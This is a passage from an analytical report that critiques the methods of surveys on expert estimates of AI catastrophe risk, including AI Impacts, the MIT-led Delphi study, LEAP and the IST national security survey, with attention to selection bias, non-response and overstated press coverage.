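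Grace's best evidence that the median risk estimate doesn't depend on committed campaigners comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent said "a great deal". Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have answered the survey to raise the alarm about it.

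The results could still depend on sceptics declining to take part. In the 2024 round, Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this motive is.

The survey's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the selection effect could plausibly be. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as willing to respond as everyone else, the 47 percent in the table would correspond to a true share of about 31 percent. If they were three times as willing, the true share would be about 23 percent. A true share as low as 10 percent seems very unlikely, because about 71 percent of the worried researchers would have had to respond to an email that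 didn't mention risk, compared with 9 percent of the others. The survey is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of the field puts the risk at 10 percent or more, but it can't establish that half does.

Selection can be much stronger when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the same question to the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, about ten times the researchers' 5 percent. The paper gives self-selection as one likely reason, along with changes to the question, the difference between the two populations and more than two years of progress in AI.

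The list itself can also leave people out. Scientific American reported that the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell had criticized the survey for omitting ethics venues. When AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023, researchers who had published in the added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. This suggests that the choice among technical venues matters little, but it doesn't show what ethicists would have said. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. A scientist who thought AI had reached a dead end might well have chosen another career, and so wouldn't be on any list of AI authors.

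### Why so few name extinction as their greatest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got a result that seems to contradict AI Impacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that 3 percent of over 4,000 researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. According to the team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the respondents came from more than 90 countries and worked in universities, companies and governments. They answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. The team found that sorting the replies by hand captured the range of issues better than automated methods did.

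Both results can be true of the same people. Imagine 100 researchers, 45 of whom think there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction. All 45 also think AI is certain to spread false information and already does. When asked for their greatest worry, 42 of the 45 name false information or some other present harm, and three name extinction. A newspaper could report that 45 percent of these researchers see a serious chance of extinction, or that only 3 percent worry about it most, and either number would be correct.

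In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 percent of worsening economic inequality. With so many serious concerns, even a researcher who takes extinction seriously may put another one first.

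Readers also can't infer the share of respondents who give extinction a high probability from the share who name it as their top concern. One respondent might put the chance at 1 percent and still worry about it most because the loss would be so great, while another might put it at 20 percent but worry more about losing a job next year.

The UCL question does not prompt respondents to think about extinction, which answers Dietterich's complaint. But it records only the first thing they think to write down. The count also depends on how the team sorted the replies, since a worry about "losing control" could mean the end of humanity or a badly supervised hospital system.

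A question about people's greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else, so the team goes too far when it answers the question in its summary's headline with "Our survey suggests not". In the summary itself, the team is more careful and says the answers are valuable for what they show about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

Grace says the UCL team's survey had a response rate of 4 percent, didn't explain clearly how it chose its population, reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is comparing it with a rival survey, but these would be real weaknesses. They probably don't explain the gap between the two results, though. If the true share whose greatest worry is extinction were 30 percent instead of 3, those people would have to be about one-fourteenth as likely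 to respond as everyone else. The difference between the questions is a much simpler explanation.

### Other surveys and other questions

Several smaller surveys also show how much the answers depend on the question. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who contacted 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences and received 524 responses. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so we can't tell from this result what share would put the chance at 10 percent or more.

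The Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors in 2023 where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72 percent were optimistic and 17 percent pessimistic. This is close to the AI Impacts finding that most researchers consider good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but it is weak evidence of how likely the professors think extinction is. A professor who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 70 percent chance of great benefits could reasonably be optimistic.

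In February 2025, Field published a survey that looked more closely at why experts disagree. Field invited 1,090 AI experts, and about 10 percent, or roughly 110 people, responded. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the low response rate could add substantial bias. The survey is more useful for its questions than its percentages, because Field asked how convincing experts found particular accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The answers can show where two people who give different probabilities disagree.

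In the most recent result, Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster progress.

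Researchers may have changed their minds, given how far AI has advanced since 2023, but the new figure is weak evidence of a shift in the field until it is clear how the respondents were chosen and how many declined. The new question is about the most advanced systems, while the earlier one was about the overall rate of progress across all projects. A researcher could want a pause at the largest companies and faster progress everywhere else. The samples may differ as well. If the new respondents came from an open link or from referrals, people who wanted a slowdown would have had more reason to answer and to pass the survey on.

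## Panels of AI specialists built by nomination and invitation

People who publish at machine-learning conferences know how AI systems work, but many AI risks also depend on subjects such as biological weapons, fraud, employment and elections. No list covers everyone who studies these subjects. Researchers who want a wider panel usually recruit a mix of people who have published relevant papers, staff of companies and think tanks, their own contacts, and people those contacts suggest.

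Organisers who build a panel by nomination and invitation have to decide who counts as an expert. A survey of conference authors leaves most of that decision to the conferences' reviewers. If organisers write their own rule, a strict one may exclude people with useful knowledge, and a loose one may admit people who are mainly enthusiasts.

### How the MIT-led Delphi study found its experts

One large recent panel of this kind took part in a Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

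The team recruited through four channels. It emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. At least two of these channels involved referrals, the database and the nominations by participants.

To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Policy documents and well-circulated preprints counted as contributions. The team screened people with questions at the start of the survey, so eligibility was largely self-reported. Nearly 99 percent of the panel qualified through their jobs, and 84 percent met both conditions.

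Saeri and colleagues could track responses only from people invited through the database or participants' nominations. They invited 826 people this way, of whom 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. If those 163 are among the panel's 272 experts, the other 109 (40 percent) came through the public form and the professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

The team doesn't report results by recruitment channel, although the channels could matter a great deal. If the 163 tracked experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 8 percent on average, and the other 109 put it at 16 percent, the average for the whole panel would be about 11 percent. Including the 109 would then move the risk into the group with at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other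 experts. They have published their data, so an outside researcher could compare the channels if the files record how each person joined.

The paper's author list, which includes many of the panellists, gives some idea of how the panel clustered by institution. Five people on the list are from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, four are from the AI Standards Lab and four are from one centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Colleagues often share an outlook, which is why the air-pollution elicitation that Knol and colleagues described allowed only one expert per organisation. But a field with few specialist institutions will produce some clusters however the organisers recruit.

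The panel provides little evidence of what officials think. Among members who gave an employer, 12 worked in government, compared with 102 at universities and 9 at companies that build the most advanced AI. Seventy-nine percent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

### Three rounds and the people who left

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, the team showed the experts charts of the panel's answers along with anonymous comments.

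Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21 percent) did not. Dropout can create a false impression of agreement if people who find their views far from the group's are more likely to leave. In this study, though, the number of raters for the most and least popular risks equals the number of people in the full panel who claimed expertise in them, which suggests that the averages include the earlier answers of people who left. If so, their views still counted, but the team couldn't learn whether the later comments would have changed their minds.

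Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that having experts rate only their own subject also has a drawback, since people who choose to work on a risk probably consider it more serious than most people do. They also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but only twentieth on severity, as rated by its own specialists. On this risk, at least, the specialists were less alarmed than their colleagues.

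### What counted as a catastrophe

In its best-known result, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. These estimates were for "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. The panel estimated that if they took practical and cost-effective measures, five risks would stay above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

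For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale described each level in ten areas, including deaths, money, privacy and democracy. Harm was catastrophic if it involved more than one million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, or something comparably grave but harder to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

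The thresholds for money and deaths are far from equivalent, since together they equate a death with a loss of $100,000. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it after experts in a pilot pointed out that this was too low. Some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. However, the next level down, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct box to choose.

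Even $100 billion may be easy to reach if losses add up over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on another panel expected losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progressed slowly. Interpolating between these figures gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who attributed 60 percent of this to AI could call AI-enabled crime catastrophic without expecting any single disaster, or any deaths. At least one member of the Delphi panel reasoned in annual totals, writing that the costs of discrimination by AI would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year.

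The form of the question may also have raised the figures. A respondent with no idea how bad a risk was might spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20 percent on catastrophe. The highest average in the study was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities. The experts surely knew more than that, but any who put a few points on every level to express uncertainty would have raised the averages.

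The count of 18 is also uncertain. False information averaged 12.8 percent, with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so a different sample of similar experts could have put it below the 10 percent line. Saeri and colleagues call that line a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold. They didn't assess the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes will happen, and readers can't calculate it from the separate figures because the outcomes are probably correlated.

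These details can easily get lost when people repeat the result. On MIT's public project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 18-of-24 figure is the first takeaway, and the thresholds appear further down. The team's forum announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, gives the thresholds in its opening paragraph. A reader who sees only the takeaway will probably imagine mass deaths, though an expert could have answered with financial losses in mind.

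Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, citing US dam safety guidelines. Those guidelines deal largely with floods that kill people, so the argument is strong for engineered viruses but much weaker for a risk that reaches the threshold for catastrophe through years of fraud.

The result is therefore good evidence that a broad group of specialists expects serious harm from many kinds of AI risk, but not that they see a one-in-ten chance of each of 18 separate disasters on the scale of a million deaths.

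### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that answers a new survey from the Forecasting Research Institute roughly every month. When the institute published the first results in November 2025, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public.

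LEAP relies much more on lists than the Delphi study did. The team chose computer scientists from the most-cited authors in AI and researchers with top-rated conference papers. It found economists through publications, conferences and an existing panel of leading economists, and industry staff through their work on major AI models or their jobs at well-funded companies. For policy specialists, it listed 62 think tanks and research groups and, where it could, randomly chose five staff members from each. It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

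The team also invited 172 people whom other invited respondents had recommended. It asked each respondent to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This helps guard against homophily, because a worried expert has to think of some sceptics. But those sceptics may decline the invitation, and respondents may not know any whose work they respect.

Murphy and colleagues report that the referred experts averaged 11.6 years of experience and 75 percent had a postgraduate degree, both close to the figures for the whole panel. They don't report whether the referred experts' forecasts differed from those of the other panellists. That comparison would be useful because the other panellists come from known lists and answered the same questions.

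Fewer than one in ten of the people on the lists took part. About 11 percent of the policy specialists joined, compared with 3 percent of the industry staff. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members who work on AI risk, made up 28 percent of respondents and 14 percent of invitees. These figures use a broad definition that counts anyone whose work focused on AI safety as having ties to the movement.

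The team could correct for this because it had looked up the traits of the people it invited. It used raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the target population on several traits. The weighting reduced the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism to 12 percent. Across the expert questions, the typical change in the median forecast was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations.

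This is encouraging, but Murphy and colleagues tested three surveys about AI progress, science and adoption. People inside and outside effective altruism might well agree about how much electricity AI will use but disagree about whether it will kill millions. Raking also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how worried people were about AI before they were invited.

Panelists' fields of work seem to make little difference to their forecasts. According to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20. The team identified members of each group in quite different ways, so the choice of starting list probably didn't affect these forecasts much. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, though, the tests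 could have missed moderate differences.

Careful sampling can make a panel represent expert opinion better, but it doesn't make that opinion more accurate. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so the jump came from a handful of correct answers, but it still took a few weeks when the median expert had expected it to take five years.

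### When votes became probabilities

A survey can go wrong after sampling, as an early LEAP result shows. The team described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

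A forecast of votes differs from a probability because panellists with very different expectations can give the same answer. One who answers 23 percent might be certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose "rapid". Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody would. The first is certain that rapid progress will be a minority view, while the second sees a 23 percent chance that it will be undeniable.

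The paper's original wording described a result that the survey did not produce. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected the paper. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

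The institute asked the panel about catastrophes between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This would now mean more than 800 million deaths. Forecasting Research Institute reported the median expert's forecasts for catastrophes related to AI:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
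|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median estimate of the chance of this by 2050 was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record, not their interest in AI, so the high expert figure is hard to dismiss as specialists exaggerating the importance of their own subject.

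The same panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI disaster ranges from 0.08 to 62 percent, depending on the size of the disaster, the date and the assumed speed of progress.

### Smaller surveys of specialists

Other teams have used smaller panels to ask what to do about AI risks. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 specialists to rate research priorities in AI reliability and security, and 53 (about 10 percent) completed the survey. It covered 105 research areas, about twice the number of respondents, so a few enthusiasts for one area could move it far up the ranking. The results are useful as a list of promising ideas, but small differences in rank mean very little.

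*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, December 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible safety measures. The respondents included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. The most popular measures were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent pre-release audits of models, and pre-release risk assessments. Support from several professions is more persuasive than the same level of support from AI safety researchers alone, because these groups have different reasons to favour or oppose a measure. But with 76 people divided among that many subjects, the panel had few from each.

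Both surveys followed an earlier one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. For that earlier survey, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts and received 51 responses (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that companies developing AGI should assess risks before releasing a model. The survey is now mainly a record of what specialists supported in 2023, before much of the current regulation existed.

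The survey of 92 carefully chosen people had a response rate of 55 percent, more than five times that of O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The higher rate doesn't make it more representative, because it doesn't measure how the team chose whom to invite, which is where most of the selection happens. A team that picks its respondents this way can expect many of them to reply, perhaps because they know the organisers or care about the topic.

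### Whether nominated panels give different answers

The surveys with comparable questions on catastrophe still differ in their wording:

| Survey | Outcome | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
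| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| MIT-led Delphi, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The AI Impacts figure, from a sample drawn entirely from publication lists, falls between LEAP's two figures for the end of the century. The outcomes differ, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without threatening extinction, and disempowerment need not kill anyone. Still, the two surveys provide no evidence that adding economists, policy specialists and referrals leads to very different estimates of the worst risks. This is a weak test of referral, because most of LEAP's invitees also came from lists.

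The Delphi figures look higher than LEAP's. LEAP's experts thought that if a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Given the 62 percent chance of such a disaster by 2050, that makes the chance by 2031 about 16 percent. If the institute meant one in four as the overall chance, the figure would be 25 percent. Either number covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires only 50 deaths. The Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths, and at least 10 percent to 17 other risks.

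The questions could account for the whole gap between the Delphi study and LEAP, even if the Delphi study's open form and network recruitment had no effect. The Delphi scale counted harm to privacy and democracy and let experts add up losses over several years, whereas LEAP asked about an event. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, while LEAP reported medians. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment without a time limit, the median was 5 percent but the average was 16.2 percent. A similar difference among the Delphi experts would reverse the comparison with LEAP.

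Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, but the thresholds for a disaster again differ. Tournament participants put the chance of a disaster that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. LEAP's experts considered a disaster of about that size and put the chance at 0.08 percent under slow progress and 1 percent under rapid progress. Most of the apparent disagreement between the groups disappears when the thresholds are similar.

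The smaller surveys on safety measures and research priorities cannot be compared in this way, and neither can the survey of US national security professionals, because nobody has put their questions to a random sample from a list. A fair test would be to ask referred and listed experts the same question at the same time and publish the two groups' answers separately. LEAP already has both groups on its panel, so the institute could run this test without recruiting anyone new.

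## A survey of US national security professionals recruited through networks

LEAP's organisers could list highly cited AI authors and think-tank staff, but no outside researcher has a comparable list of the US officials who deal with AI in defence, intelligence and diplomacy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reached some of them through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 respondents. IST's survey is probably the most detailed public one so far on what people in this field think about AI risk.

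IST announced the project in October 2025 in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another think tank, supported it. IST wanted to learn how national security professionals weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against the benefits of having it. In the report's foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, argue that what decision-makers believe about AI matters as much as what AI can do. To measure those beliefs, the survey mainly needs respondents who make or shape decisions.

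### How IST recruited its respondents

IST wanted to survey practitioners and experts with significant experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, military planning, diplomacy or AI policy. It aimed for 100 respondents, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took about 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. IST offered $150 to everyone who finished.

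These figures imply a response rate of 32 percent, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not make clear whether the 350 invitations include the people whom participants suggested. If IST invited each of them itself, 32 percent is correct. If participants forwarded the survey to colleagues, some of the 111 respondents may not have been among the 350. If 30 respondents came that way, for example, only 81 of the 350 people invited would have answered, or 23 percent, and nobody would know how many others had ignored a forwarded link.

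The report also doesn't give the number of respondents who came through suggestions or the length of the referral chains, so it's impossible to estimate how much homophily and the choice of seeds affected the results. The seeds came from the professional networks of a think tank that works on AI risk, so the sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations.

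FLI also has a position on the subject, and in October 2025, the month IST announced the project, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Under IST's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, staff develop their own work, and the survey's four authors take sole responsibility for the analysis. Two of the four work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Nothing published suggests that FLI altered the results. Its involvement is more likely to have affected the choice of questions and, if the invitation named FLI, who was willing to respond.

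### What the respondents said about catastrophe

The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

The answers are so far apart that few of them are close to the median. Some of the spread may come from different readings of the question. Some respondents might count an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment for two days as outside human control, while others might have in mind the much more serious case of a system that nobody can ever shut down. Someone thinking of the first case could easily answer 75 percent and someone thinking of the second 15 percent, even if they agreed on how likely each case was.

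The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked about the chance of a catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Twenty-six percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. According to IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many respondents therefore seem to think humans could lose control of AI without millions of people dying.

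The extinction result is lower than one might expect from a sample recruited through networks. In the AI Impacts survey, which drew its respondents from publication lists, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The questions differ, and IST offered ranges while AI Impacts let respondents type a number. But the comparison does not support the idea that network recruitment filled the IST survey with people who expect extinction.

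### The 61 percent who called the risk too high

IST's most prominent result is that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. On acceptable risk, IST asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents chose a limit below 1 percent, while 26 percent chose 5 percent or higher. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a level.

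If all 111 people answered this question, about 27 declined to name a level and about 84 named one. Only 56 people gave concrete answers about both the acceptable risk and the actual risk, so about 28 of those who named an acceptable level must have given no usable estimate of the actual risk. The 61 percent is therefore a share of those 56 people, about half of the sample.

Of the 56 people, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. IST's figure combines the 25 and the nine. But someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and would accept 4 percent could have chosen "one percent to under five percent" both times, and IST would count them as seeing the risk at or above the acceptable level. The 25 who clearly considered the risk too high are 45 percent of the 56, or 23 percent of all 111 respondents.

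Even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 61 percent could be slightly under half. Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drop the words "at or", writing in one place that most respondents believe current risk levels "already exceed their own personal threshold". The data don't show this, and the question was about the years up to 2050, not the present.

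### Whom the sample describes

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and people who have worked on the National Security Council staff. Eighty-five percent already worked on AI risks and opportunities as part of their jobs, and 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16 percent for intelligence.

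Most people in national security presumably don't work on AI policy, so a sample made up mostly of specialists could give a very different result from the profession as a whole. Suppose that one in ten national security professionals works on AI risks, and that 44 percent of these specialists see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 percent of their colleagues. In a sample with IST's mix of 85 percent specialists and 15 percent others, 40 percent would see at least that chance, which matches IST's result. In the whole profession, the share would be 21 percent. This gap would exist even if everyone who received the survey had answered it honestly.

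The excess of AI specialists matters less if the purpose is to learn what decision-makers believe, because specialists write many of the memos and rules. The more serious problem for that purpose is that the report combines the answers of current and former officials. A retired general may still have influence but no longer signs orders, and about 14 of the respondents had never worked for the US government. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Reiner describing the respondents as "the ones that actually have to make decisions". That is true of some of them, but readers can't tell how many, or whether those still in office gave different answers. IST has invited outside researchers to analyse the data further, and they could usefully start by separating current officials from former ones.

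The survey is even weaker evidence of how large the risk is. IST asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI arriving. Nineteen people, or about one in six, gave dates in an impossible order. Two had reversed them, and the team corrected those. For the other 17, it kept the middle date and discarded the rest. An interviewer of the kind Morgan describes would have noticed the contradiction and asked about it. Respondents who made this mistake may still know a lot about defence policy, but their percentages deserve less trust.

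One result looks like an error in the form or the data. More than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI as extremely concerning, but none gave that rating to any other diplomatic or geopolitical risk on the list. Such complete agreement is hard to believe among about a hundred people who worry about AI.

### How far non-response could move the results

Readers can calculate how much the missing answers could change the results without guessing why people declined. The method, known as worst-case bounds, is the one used in the earlier example of a field with 80 specialists.

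If all 111 respondents answered the question about catastrophe, 44 of them put the chance at 5 percent or more. Another 239 people received an invitation but didn't complete the survey. The share among all 350 could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent (44/350), if none of the 239 held this view, to 81 percent (283/350), if all of them did. The range would be wider if some of the 111 skipped the question, as the figure of 56 suggests.

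Both extremes are unlikely. More plausibly, people who hold a view are somewhat more willing to answer a survey about it. The last column of the table shows what the true share would be if they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else.

| View | Respondents who hold it | Possible range among the 350 | If holders were twice as willing to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | 31–99% | 93% |
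| At least a 10% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 87% | 28–96% | 78% |
| AI will raise the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% | 17–85% | 37% |
| At least a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 40% | 13–81% | 25% |

The worst-case ranges are wide for every question, but some results are more sensitive than others to who chose to respond. If only half of those invited saw at least a 10 percent chance of losing control, people with that view would have to have responded at about seven times the rate of the others to produce the survey's result, which seems unlikely. A much smaller difference in response rates could produce the majority who expect more escalation with China.

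The selection could also have underrepresented worried people, since an official in a sensitive post might be more worried than most and less free to answer questions. If people who saw at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe were half as likely to respond as others, their true share would be 57 percent.

Respondents' views on speed and safety give some indirect evidence about who took part. Thirty-two percent leaned towards safety in developing AI, 29 percent leaned towards speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. If the survey had mainly attracted people who wanted to raise the alarm, safety would probably have led speed by much more than three percentage points. Twenty respondents also said that AI would never progress from human-level ability to superintelligence, so the sample includes some sceptics, although it isn't clear whether it includes enough of them.

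All of these calculations cover only the 350 people IST invited, assuming that this number includes everyone who had a chance to answer. They can't account for officials whom neither IST nor its contacts thought of.

### How IST presented the survey

In their methods chapter, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the sample a non-representative convenience sample and warn that it probably includes too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. They add that the results may not apply outside the United States.

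In the foreword, however, Shanahan and Reiner write that the survey rests on conversations with more than 100 experts, a sample size chosen so that the audience was "not overly biased in either direction". But a large sample doesn't correct for bias, as the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 showed. Most of what they call conversations were online questionnaires.

Shanahan and Reiner also say that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety is "already tilted toward caution". With 111 respondents, a lead of 32 percent to 29 percent is three or four people.

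The press release makes a plainer mistake when it reports that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to move beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. In the report, 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave for this outcome, not the share who expected it. If all 111 respondents had answered 33 percent, the median would be the same, but all of them would have thought the event unlikely.

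In the published figures, about a quarter of the answers put the probability of a loss of control at 75 percent or higher, and no more than half put it above 33 percent. The share of respondents who considered a loss of control more likely than not must therefore be between about a quarter and a half. The press release's figure could be close to the true share, but only by coincidence. IST's web page for the survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, repeats the mistake.

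Speakers at the launch event made stronger claims than the report supports. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, far too low to support that claim. Melissa Hopkins, who advised on the biological questions, said that 70 percent believed AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. In the report, 33 percent believed this and another 37 percent expected it within two to three years.

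Other details changed between the report and the press release. The press release gives the 61 percent figure but omits that only 56 people answered both questions, though the web page keeps the phrase "of those who answered both questions". The press release also has 93 percent of the cybersecurity respondents in favour of "mandatory regulations". In the report, 93 percent chose some form of regulatory standard, and only 26 percent, about 11 of the 42 people who answered that section, chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

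Each of these changes made the result sound stronger or more certain. The most likely explanation is ordinary simplification by people who wanted attention for their work, but someone who read only the press release would think the profession was considerably more alarmed than the data show.

### What news reports kept and lost

The headline of *Dozens of current, former officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026), in the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, was careful because it described how many people saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of AI, without making a claim about officials in general. According to the summary line below it, nearly half of respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. This is slightly off, because the report's 47 percent covers only respondents with government experience. The figure for all respondents is about 41 percent.

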